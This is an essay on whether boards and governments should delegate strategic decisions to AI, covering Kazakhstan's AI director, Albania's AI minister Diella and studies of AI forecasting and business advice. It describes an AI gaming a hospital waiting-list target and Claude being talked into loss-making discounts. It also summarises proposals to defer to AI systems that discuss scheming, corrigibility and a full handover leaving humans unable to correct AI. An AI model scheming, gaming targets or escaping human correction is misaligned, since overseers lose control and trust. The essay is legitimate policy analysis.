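The legal objection came from an association of minority shareholders, which asked the financial regulator whether the appointment was lawful. According to a January 2026 TASS report, *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the association published the regulator's reply that only a natural person may be a director of any joint-stock company, including a state-owned one. The regulator relied on accountability as well as the wording of the statute, adding that an independent director needs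 professional judgement and must bear personal and fiduciary responsibility, including a duty to put the company's interests first.

The fund had defended the appointment by citing a special law under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who elects the directors, not who is eligible. He adds that people have to upload SKAI's documents, set it up for meetings and sign its postal ballots, and a court might see this as delegation, which Kazakh law prohibits for directors. He advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in. The fund or its companies would pay this compensation, at no loss to SKAI.

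SKAI kept its seat after the regulator's reply. The fund's 2025 report lists it as a director, though not as one of the four independent ones, and Samruk-Kazyna's website still listed it in late August 2026. The larger upheaval came that autumn, among human managers. Forbes.kz's *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* (2026) described the detention of managers at the fund and at its railway and uranium companies. On 1 December the fund got a new chief executive. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained the same day of ineffective boards, ordered a reform plan within a month and told the government to assess the performance of the fund's managers. He wanted their pay and bonuses to depend on results, a kind of pressure that works only on directors who have something to lose.

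### An AI minister in Albania

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister and gave it the job of removing corruption from public contracts. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website that helped people obtain official documents. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* quotes Rama's promise that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and notes that the government gave no details about who would supervise it or how to stop people from manipulating it.

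That promise is not evidence that Diella has awarded any contracts. Even if it had, Diella would resemble the software that schedules a hospital's operating rooms, since people have already decided what to buy and what counts as a good offer. The AI director in Kazakhstan, by contrast, has at least a formal vote on strategic matters.

Rama's reason for the appointment seriously challenges the argument from answerability. He told the New York Times that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins". Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) repeats the remark. Having a job and a reputation to lose makes an official answerable to the public, but it also leaves her open to bribes and threats from criminals and relatives. If a machine were really free of those pressures, citizens might get fairer tenders in exchange for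 giving up a human minister they could blame.

But the pressures could move to the people who run the machine. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) alleges that this happened, and that Diella was a cover for a scheme to embezzle public money. The article is an accusation, not a court's finding. Even if it is wrong, a system that awards contracts needs people to write its criteria and supply its data, and bidders would have good reason to find out who they are.

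A dispute over Diella's appearance shows whom people hold responsible when something goes wrong. The actress Anila Bisha lent her face and voice to the website's assistant under a contract that expired at the end of 2025, and she says she never agreed to be a minister. Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* lists the defendants in her lawsuit as the cabinet, the prime minister, a private company and the national information agency, but not Diella. A government spokeswoman called the claim unreasonable but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. Ta Nea reports that in early 2026 a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but agreed to hear the case, in which Bisha is seeking a million euros.

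Albanian voters have had less opportunity to respond. They elected the new parliament in May 2025, and Rama first floated the idea of an AI minister in August, so nobody voted on it. They can remove him at the next election, which would satisfy the weaker standard of legitimacy, which requires only that people can dismiss whoever installed the system. Danaher's stricter standard would also require the government to let bidders and citizens see and dispute the factors behind each award. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

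## The case for delegating strategy, wholly or by degrees

A leader can be held accountable for her decisions, which is a reason to let her make them, but this reason weakens the more reliably a machine would decide better. Supporters of delegation can therefore begin with the evidence that formal methods outperform experts, which psychologists have been collecting for almost a century.

### Formulas against experts

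In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of how 3,000 Illinois prisoners had fared on parole. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts thought favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe that this was the first comparison of its kind.

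Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had gathered about twenty such studies for a book in 1954. He contrasted clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. The formula did at least as well in every study but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie. In one study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their personality tests. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

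*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest test of Meehl's conclusion, found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. In an earlier report on the same project, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the expert and 64 were roughly equal. To be favoured, a method had to lead by roughly the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and less in none, and their experience made little difference. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so there was no field in which a board could expect experts to do better.

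These studies covered many kinds of prediction, including whether firms would go bankrupt, but most were about people's health or behaviour. Each study needed similar cases and an outcome that somebody could check, and a board making a one-off decision to close a dozen clinics has neither.

The results extend somewhat beyond large, tidy data sets. Burgess gave every fact the same weight. Another researcher, Wittman, built a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Its weights came from judgement, and some inputs were as vague as impressions of character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right about 90 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists about 52 per cent. The hospital's directors could similarly rate each clinic on staff loyalty and difficulty of travel, then let a fixed formula combine the ratings. But psychologists could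 tell that such formulas worked by counting the results afterwards.

The studies' implications for language models are less clear. Grove and Meehl count a method as mechanical only if its predictions are precisely reproducible. A language model does not meet this standard if it recommends closure one day and expansion the next from the same documents. The evidence more strongly supports a leader who uses a tested formula, or a model she has tested in the same way, than one who asks a chatbot for its opinion.

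As with any forecast, someone still has to judge the value of the outcomes a formula predicts. When a formula and human judges predict equally well, Grove and Meehl count the tie in favor of the formula because it usually costs less, whereas a board might count it in favor of the directors, who can answer for the choice.

### When a better source replaces one's own reasons

If a system has a better record than the board, the directors could add its verdict to their own reasons or let it replace those reasons. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended replacement for authorities that tell people what to do. One example is an arbitrator, who settles a dispute by weighing the reasons that already apply to the two sides. If the two sides treated her ruling as one more reason and weighed everything again, they would count the same reasons twice and lose the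 benefit of having asked her. For Raz, an authority is normally justified when people would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying it than by deciding for themselves.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing for the strongest form of epistemic deference. If someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what a source believes than by relying on herself, the source's belief should replace her own reasons.

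A hypothetical example shows the appeal of delegation. Suppose that a board is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and an AI system on 85 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 36 per cent of questions, and the system will be right in about 71 per cent of those disagreements. If the board always follows the system, it will be right 85 per cent of the time. If it overrules the system in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, it will be right 77.5 per cent of the time.

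A board that never forms its own view also loses a way to tell when the system is more likely to be wrong. On the same numbers, the board and the system are right about 93 per cent of the time when they agree, but the system is right 71 per cent of the time when they disagree. A board that knew it disagreed might accept a 29 per cent risk of error when choosing a supplier but want a trial before closing a clinic.

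The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has objected that someone who sets aside her own reasons has no basis for noticing when an authority says something outrageous, and Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers. A defender of replacing one's own reasons with an authority's can answer that people still use their own reasons to decide whether a source is an authority on the question. But a director who uses her knowledge of the villages to decide whether to trust an answer about them is already weighing that answer.

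Deferring to an AI system is harder when it cannot show how it reached its verdict. But patients defer to doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, so opacity alone does not rule out deference. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that in strategy, performance is mandatory and explanation sometimes optional, and that when people do require an explanation, it is often to audit a decision or hold someone accountable.

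A doctor's patients rely on more than her past results, however. She has passed examinations, her colleagues can challenge her, and she often refers patients whose illnesses are outside her field. An opaque system may answer questions it handles badly as fluently as those it handles well, and its vendor may replace the version that produced the record. A long record on the same kind of question can make up for much of this. Such a record rarely exists for strategy, so the board has to rely more on an explanation, which an opaque system cannot give.

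Raz also allowed that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. The hospital group's purpose may be one of them. If so, the directors could defer to the system on how many nurses will resign but still decide for themselves what they owe the towns.

### The pressure of competition

A leader may delegate strategy because her rivals have. Csaszar and colleagues cite algorithmic trading as a precedent. Once machines were shown to perform better on a verified measure, competition quickly led firms to hand decisions over to them, without first having to settle whether the programs understood markets.

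A trading firm can count a program's profits every evening and cap its losses. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that in strategy, feedback is slower, the causes of a result are harder to identify, and the objective is less clear. The hospital board could feel the same pressure as a trading firm without having the same evidence. If a rival chain lets an AI system plan its expansion and then grows, the board may copy it before anyone knows whether the system or a rising population caused the growth.

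Delegating strategy to AI may help one firm without helping all of them. In Gans's analysis, a firm with an AI strategist can make more believable commitments to build capacity, because rivals expect an algorithm to stick to its plan. A firm with a human strategist tends to respond with new products or a different position in the market. Customers may benefit from more investment and variety, but the firms' profits may fall. According to Csaszar and colleagues' summary of a paper by Neshenko and Ryall, AI strategists that learn from feedback and look only a limited distance ahead might settle into stable patterns in which innovation stops until people introduce new ideas.

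Competition therefore gives a single leader a reason to delegate that has little to do with whether delegation is wise for everyone. It also gives rivals a reason to agree on limits together, if each can check that the others comply.

### Two ladders

A leader can delegate some strategic decisions and keep others. Csaszar and colleagues distinguish the kind of reasoning a task demands from how much discretion an organisation gives the machine that does it, which people often confuse.

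They answer the first by extending the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal reasoning. At level 1, a strategist asks what will happen if present trends continue. The hospital group can project next year's clinic visits from past numbers without knowing why visits are falling.

Level 2 concerns the effects of familiar actions. If the delivery company DoorDash noticed that customers with coupons buy more, it might send coupons to everyone. But coupons cause only some customers to buy, so sending them to those customers would be enough. The hospital board could make a similar mistake if it compared towns that had lost their clinics with towns that had kept them. Some towns in the first group may already have been losing people and jobs, which would make the closures look more harmful than they were.

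Level 3 covers actions the organisation has never taken, so the strategist has to apply what she knows from elsewhere. Apple had successfully designed its own phone chips and reasoned that the same approach would improve its laptops. The board might ask whether mobile clinics that work in another country would work on its mountain roads.

At level 4, the strategist builds a new causal model to solve a new problem, as Sam Walton did when he arranged Walmart's shops in a way that solved a supply-chain problem. Most of the data needed to test such a model don't exist until someone pays to launch it. AI can recombine ideas and expose hidden assumptions at this level, but Csaszar and colleagues regard framing the problem and composing the theory as distinctly human work. At the lower levels too, they leave problem framing to people, though they qualify parts of this with "at present" and "at least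 for now".

Their second ladder has four tiers, which resemble the career of a human strategist.

| Tier | Comparable job | What the AI system does | Example in the hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | Gathers and summarises information | Reports on bed use and rival hospitals |
| 2. Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes options within a frame that people set | Drafts plans for keeping the clinics open |
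| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions under explicit limits | Moves nurses between clinics each week |
| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments | Decides whether to close the clinics |

A system's position on one ladder need not match its position on the other. A system that only extrapolates trends could run the nurses' rota at tier 3, while one that invents a new kind of rural hospital might stay at tier 2. Csaszar and colleagues predict that AI will gain discretion where people can measure its performance, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They cite a joke attributed to Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech-recognition laboratory, that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. They leave open whether machines will gain authority over strategy by learning to reason causally or by some other route.

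Tiers 1 and 2 are advice, and delegation begins at tier 3. Tier 4 includes both advice and delegation, since it covers proposing a merger as well as carrying one out.

The comparison with a career also has a weakness. Some good unit managers fail when organisations promote them to jobs that demand different abilities. Likewise, a system's record in moving nurses is poor evidence about whether it should choose the group's purpose.

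### The four conditions in the hospital

Csaszar and colleagues expect four conditions to determine how fast organisations move up the tiers. The first is verifiability, or whether anyone can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly. The others are whether the organisation can contain or reverse mistakes, whether it can specify a good result without inviting people or machines to game the definition, and whether it can assign responsibility and audit the system. Three of the hospital group's decisions meet these conditions to very different degrees.

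| Condition | Scheduling operating rooms | Moving nurses between clinics | Closing the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | High: delays and idle rooms show up daily | Fair: unfilled shifts show up weekly, tired nurses later | Low: one decision, with effects over many years |
| Bounded downside | Yes: staff can change the next day's list | Yes, with a budget and a minimum staff for each clinic | Hardly, once doctors have left and buildings are sold |
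| Specifiable objective | Mostly | Partly: the board must weigh cost against continuity of care | No: the directors disagree about what the group owes the towns |
| Accountability | A named manager can audit the schedule | A named manager can audit the moves | The directors are liable but may be unable to explain the choice |

The board has good grounds to delegate the operating-room schedule. It could delegate the nurses' rota too, if it set limits and asked the nurses how the system was working. The closures fail the first three conditions and barely meet the fourth, so the board should consult the system about them but make the decision itself.

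The group could improve the conditions for delegation by dividing the decision into smaller ones. For instance, it might let the system choose two clinics to suspend for six months. The group would keep the buildings, guarantee the doctors' jobs and compare the results with those of similar towns. That would produce evidence and limit the harm. But a reversible trial might not convince the surgeons whom the group wants to recruit, so the safeguards can also make the strategy less effective.

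### Slow feedback and targets that stop working

Slow feedback makes it hard for any strategist, human or machine, to earn trust through results. Suppose that human leaders get 60 per cent of strategic choices right and a system gets 70 per cent. By common statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), a board would need about 140 scored decisions to confirm that the system was better. A scheduling system could produce that many within days, but a hospital group that makes one major strategic choice a year would need about 140 years.

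Csaszar and colleagues propose ways to judge decisions before their outcomes are known, including benchmarks, simulations and audits. For tier 4, they also propose stress tests and scorecards that show a board how much risk a system tends to take. A board can run the same system through hundreds of simulated crises, more than any chief executive would agree to. But the board cannot be sure that the simulations resemble the next crisis, and if they use real cases from the past, the system's training data may include the outcomes.

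Boards appoint human chief executives who don't have 140 scored decisions behind them either, so a supporter of delegation could complain of a double standard. The complaint is fair about accuracy, but boards accept this uncertainty about people partly because they can question and dismiss them, and partly because different leaders make different mistakes. If most hospitals in a country bought the same system, one hidden flaw could lead to clinic closures nationwide in the same year.

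The other objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the board tells a system to shorten the city hospital's waiting list, the system could close the clinics that refer patients to it. The list would get shorter, but sick people would stay at home. Human managers game targets too, but a manager who lives in the region may be ashamed to do this, while a system that follows the target literally has no reason to stop.

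The board could add more measures, such as deaths at home and distance to a doctor. It would then have to decide how much each one should count, which brings back the disagreement it had hoped to delegate.

These two objections reinforce each other. The directors care about outcomes such as whether the region is healthier in twenty years, but those results arrive too late to train or test a system. Anything they can measure by next month is a substitute, and the more decisions depend on it, the more its differences from the real aim matter. Better verification helps only if it checks the substitute against later results, which also takes time.

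### Authority before trust, or after it

On the delegation ladder, an organisation grants authority as it gathers evidence that a system deserves it. Gans gives a reason to grant some authority earlier. In his model, a strategist creates value by choosing a better course and by getting everyone else to act in line with it, and the second depends on the strategist's credibility.

A simplified example, not Gans's own, shows why control then matters most where credibility is low. Suppose that a sound plan for sharing nurses between clinics is worth 10 million if the clinics follow it and nothing if they don't. The power to impose the plan adds 1 million to its expected value if there is a 90 per cent chance that the clinics would follow it as a recommendation, and 7 million if the chance is only 30 per cent.

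Gans therefore suggests that firms could give a new AI system formal control, under human oversight, in areas where they have data but people still disagree. For example, a retailer could let AI choose between several proven supply-chain technologies, subject to a human veto. As the system builds a track record, people follow it willingly and the firm can withdraw its formal power. Store managers who have seen that stock forecasts work, for instance, will use them without being ordered to. Gans would have people keep authority over vision, ethics and identity throughout.

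The example assumes that the plan is sound. If the plan would lose 10 million, the clinics protect the group by refusing to follow it, and formal control removes that protection. The nurses may distrust the system because they dislike machines, or because they know which roads flood in March. A board cannot tell which reason applies from the level of distrust alone, so it needs separate evidence of the system's accuracy before it overrides the nurses. The four conditions describe what that evidence requires.

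Gans's result also means a system's formal power can shrink while its influence grows. A law or company rule that restricted only formal authority would miss the most trusted systems.

### Deferring to AI on the risks of AI

The same arguments appear on a much larger scale in a proposal about how humanity should manage AI itself. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. It starts from the premise that, as AI systems improve, developers who insist on human decisions will fall behind their competitors, and people will eventually be unable to control the systems through supervision.

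The post does not present this as safe. It says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. Full deference is its best guess for developers who have little time left. It also sets demanding preconditions:

- The systems must not be scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while working against them.
- They must try to do what people want even on vast, open-ended tasks whose results people cannot check.
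- They need sound judgement where feedback is poor, including in strategy, philosophy and safety research.
- They must remain "corrigible", so that a designated group of people can correct them or shut them down.
- They must keep these qualities through work that would take people years or decades.

Redwood Research recommends deferring to AI systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, and roughly as capable as the best human experts. More capable systems would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, and systems at the recommended level might already work more than thirty times faster than people. They would not have to be perfect, only good enough to make the next generation more trustworthy. If each generation did the same, the improvement could continue by itself. Redwood calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and thinks it probably exists, though this is unproven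 and the basin may be very hard to reach.

People would keep long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. They might also keep the highest strategic decisions and take the systems' advice on them, but the post doubts that this would lower the safety requirements much. If the systems do all the work those decisions depend on, the people at the top have little more than formal authority.

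By the four conditions, this is one of the worst candidates for delegation. Developers could test the systems only on smaller and safer tasks than the real one, which they must get right the first time. A mistake could be irreversible, and the objective includes questions that philosophers have not settled. Redwood Research argues that developers should defer to the systems when every alternative looks worse. It adds that with too little time left, deferring could make sense even if the systems were probably scheming. This argument supports avoiding that shortage of time at least as strongly as it supports delegating.

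Some readers doubted the post's standard of judgement. The post tentatively suggests that systems with the judgement of top experts would suffice, perhaps by combining several ways of reasoning, but experts in AI safety disagree deeply about what to do. A commenter on the forum version, *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, replied that the experts act on their own views rather than averaging them with their rivals'. Systems that copied the experts might do the same. Another commenter hoped that people could keep choosing the broad directions and defer mostly on how to carry them out.

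In June 2026, a blogger staying at the research organisation Forethought went further and proposed handing over moral questions as well. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. It calls for systems that would change their values in response to moral argument, because locking in present beliefs might lose most of what a good future could contain. Before the handover, people should have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are good at philosophy, and have coherent preferences but remain open to new arguments. The systems should also be far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions, and should have proved themselves on lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company.

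Nobody can score moral philosophy against outcomes, as they can parole forecasts. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems reason better than the best humans, but it also says that philosophers have failed to agree on the questions that matter most. Their approval would show that the systems' arguments were impressive, but a persuasive system could earn it while being wrong.

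Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already give up most decisions. The essay responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, and that people could keep control of the resources nearest to them. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election. A complete handover would, on the essay's own account, eventually give AI systems control of the legal system, and people who discovered a mistake after that would need the systems' consent to correct it.

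## How well AI systems do strategic work

Supporters and critics of delegation disagree about values and about three questions of fact: whether AI systems are good at strategic work, whether people keep their judgement while using them, and whether a human's approval changes the outcome. The first question matters to every position, because a board would hardly need an argument from responsibility to keep the decision for itself if AI systems chose directions badly, but would risk choosing a worse direction by keeping it if they chose well.

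Researchers have tested AI systems' strategic work in two main ways. Some ask experienced people whether a system's strategy looks good, which measures plausibility, though a plausible strategy can still fail. Others compare a system's forecasts or decisions with what happened afterwards.

### Plans that looked good to investors

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. For each plan, they gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest, including the solution, the market and how to reach customers. 250 people in the United States with investing experience rated ten plans each, seeing either the entrepreneur's version or the AI version of each plan without knowing which. A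 language model had already corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar, so the AI versions could not be rated higher just for having fewer mistakes.

The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and evaluators were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. GPT-3.5 beat the plans that the accelerator had rejected by 0.29 standard deviations, but it had no advantage over the accepted plans. The entrepreneurs had also found and described the problem, which is the part of the work closest to orientation.

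In a second study, the same researchers had the model score 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average scores of the competition's judges, who were venture capitalists and angel investors. On a measure of reliability, the model agreed with the judges' average (0.51) more than individual judges agreed with each other (0.25). This comparison favors the model, though, because averaging several judges' scores removes much of the noise in the individual scores.

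GPT-3.5 is now several generations out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The measure is still a problem, because investors and a language model may rate the same things highly in a business plan, and their agreement doesn't show that either can recognise a business that will succeed.

The same caution applies to a 2025 study by Doshi and colleagues, who had several language models rank sets of 60 business models. According to *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), the study found that single AI evaluations can be erratic and biased, but many combined are reliable. "Reliable" here means that the combined rankings resembled those of human experts.

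A little algebra shows what combining evaluations can and cannot do. Suppose a model's score for an option misses the option's true value by a constant bias *b*, plus a random error with standard deviation *σ* that differs each time. The expected squared error of the average of *n* scores is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

If *b* is 5 points out of 100 and *σ* is 10, the typical error is about 11 points for one score and about 5.4 for the average of 25. Averaging more scores reduces the random part of the error, but the typical error never falls below 5 because all the scores share the same bias.

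Camuffo and colleagues gave 976 managers a strategic challenge and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with Aristotle, a system that leads users through building and revising a causal theory. Experts then rated the managers' theories. GPT-4o modestly improved the average rating. Aristotle did not improve the average, but it helped experienced managers. Highly educated managers who used it became more confident without producing better theories. The researchers deliberately tested a stripped-down version with three of Aristotle's ten software agents, so the full system might do better.

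### The same fashionable advice for everyone

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) found a shared bias in the leading models they tested for the Harvard Business Review. They gave seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, seven choices between two strategies, and ran each choice 50 times. One choice was whether a company should offer something distinctive or compete on low cost, and another was whether it should use technology to help its workers or to replace them. Almost every model preferred to offer something distinctive, help workers and focus on the long term. The models differed noticeably only on whether to explore new markets or make the most of existing ones.

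Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce ChatGPT's bias. In more than 15,000 trials, the researchers changed the wording, asked for the pros and cons, and promised a reward. On the choices about distinctive products and helping workers, the share of biased answers fell by less than 2 per cent. On the other five choices, answers moved by 22 per cent on average, sometimes towards the bias and sometimes away from it. Much of this movement came from the order of the options, which has nothing to do with which strategy is better. Reversing the order made the biased answer 19 per cent less likely.

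Describing the company didn't help much either. The researchers told ChatGPT, briefly or in detail, that it was advising a bank, a technology start-up, a traditional construction firm or a Chinese company. This changed the share of biased answers by only 11 per cent on average. The 15,000 trials used only ChatGPT, although *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the impression that they covered all seven models. The evidence that prompts and context make little difference therefore comes from one product.

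Romasanta and colleagues attribute the bias to the training text, in which "differentiation" has more positive associations than "commoditization" and articles about bold start-ups outnumber those about efficient supply chains. McBride (2026) similarly traces the strengths and weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data, and calls them "mean articulation machines". The explanation is plausible, but the trials don't separate it from other possible causes. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who like optimistic advice could produce the same bias.

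The trials measured how similar the advice was, not how good. Romasanta and colleagues reason that neutral models would choose each option about half the time, but a good adviser would choose distinctive products more often if most firms were better off with them. The answers changed little with the company and a lot with the order of the options, which is stronger evidence of a fault. To show that the advice was wrong, researchers would need cases in which the fashionable strategy is known to fail.

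They would also need human advisers for comparison. Rogelberg refers to the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consultants often provide only an "impression of value". If consultants follow fashion as closely as ChatGPT does, a firm loses little by switching to the cheaper source. But fashionable advice can become worse as more firms take it. A hospital group known for cancer care gains less from that reputation once every rival has taken the same advice.

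When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended both strategies at once. Asked about the rural clinics, it might tell the hospital board to both become a specialist network and strengthen local care. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap" and advise leaders to treat such answers as a warning. They go a little too far, because a third option, such as transferring the clinics to the county, can be better than either strategy. But by Van den Steen's definition, a plan to do everything is hardly a strategy, because it doesn't guide the people who hire and build.

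### Forecasts checked against money raised

The best evidence that AI systems can do strategic work well comes from forecasts of real events. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for new products. All the projects started after the models' training data ended and were still raising money when the predictions were made public, so neither the models nor the people could have known the answers.

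The models and the human judges read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and how much they had raised so far. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each one won. They also recruited 346 managers, who judged three pairs each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

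The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Rearranging the formula gives the typical (root mean square) error in places, which is easier to picture.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error in places | Pairs in the right order |
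|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 9 | 67% |
| The managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 11 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 12 | 52% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 | 50% |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The researchers also tried averaging forecasts and combining people with models, but neither beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

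The gap between Gemini and the managers is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with the best investor is less certain, with a *p*-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Three investors are also too few to represent their profession. The managers' ranking used little more than one person's judgement for each comparison, so errors didn't cancel out as they usually do when many people answer the same question. The paper is still a draft. Its introduction says the best investor judged about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, but the 67 per cent in its results fits the rank correlation better.

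A leader also has to pick a model before seeing the results, which is harder than it looks from the table. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems, although they did well on most common benchmarks. One of Google's small open models beat a larger version from the same family. So a board that had bought a model with an excellent general reputation could have received much worse forecasts than one that had bought Gemini. Stronger models have appeared since the tournament in autumn 2025, but their general scores don't guarantee better forecasts.

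Even so, the result weakens the claim that past data cannot help with new ventures. The summaries described products nobody had sold before, and several models still ranked them well. Felin and Holweg could reply that the models were predicting how the public would react to other people's ideas, not generating ideas. That is fair, but investors do much the same when they choose among start-ups.

Csaszar and colleagues report in their overview that Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning models trained on long historical records can outperform human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market will react to a takeover. But the share price on the day a takeover is announced reflects investors' forecast of whether the deal will pay off, so this measure falls between a rating and a real outcome.

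Reports in September 2026 credited an AI system with the first machine win in one of Metaculus's seasonal cups, where people compete to forecast public events. Entrants give each event a probability and score higher the more probability they gave the actual outcome. A win over human forecasters across many subjects would be stronger evidence than a win on Kickstarter projects. But this result covers only one season, and the organisers choose the questions.

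Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Kanis and colleagues (2026) in which people who used a language model considered more aspects of a strategic problem, but in less depth, and made no better predictions than before.

### Advice and management in real shops

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya who, unlike forecasters, had to act on their predictions. The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Half the owners, chosen at random, could send questions over WhatsApp to a version of GPT-4 set up as a Kenyan business adviser. The others received an online business guide. Four in five owners had never used generative AI before the trial.

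The researchers found no clear average effect on revenues or profits. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the AI adviser lowered the performance of owners who had been doing badly by nearly 10 per cent and may have raised that of owners who had been doing well by more than 15 per cent. The evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently is firmer than the estimate of the stronger owners' gain.

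This result is the reverse of the one for business plans, where GPT-3.5 helped most with the weakest plans. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers, and others found ways to keep working through power cuts.

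The researchers conclude that the adviser amplified the owners' judgement, but they didn't measure judgement directly. Owners with healthy businesses may also have had more money to try things and more customers to sell extras to. An owner close to failure can lose a lot from a price cut that a richer owner would survive. A trial could separate these explanations by giving struggling owners spare cash as well as advice, or by having an experienced manager choose which advice they follow.

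The models' fashionable advice in the later trials favored distinctive products over low prices, but GPT-4's advice to Kenyan shopkeepers in this trial regularly included lowering prices. So generic advice varies between settings, and a leader can't correct for it simply by leaning towards low cost.

Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business in its San Francisco office and make the decisions itself. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the model sold items at a loss and gave products away, and the shop was soon losing money. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the shop had largely stopped losing money after the company introduced newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The company made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the newer models.

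A human manager would easily have run the shop better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. But the trial had no comparison group, and the customers included Anthropic staff, who enjoyed talking the model into discounts. The trial is therefore a poor measure of ordinary trade, but a useful test of how the system performs when people try to exploit it, as rivals and suppliers would.

### Analogies, simulated companies and simulated wars

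Leaders considering a step they have never taken often look for precedents elsewhere. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) compared how well people and eight language models find and match such analogies in business. According to Csaszar and colleagues, people often missed valid analogies but rarely used false ones, while the models missed few but added many that were coherent but spurious.

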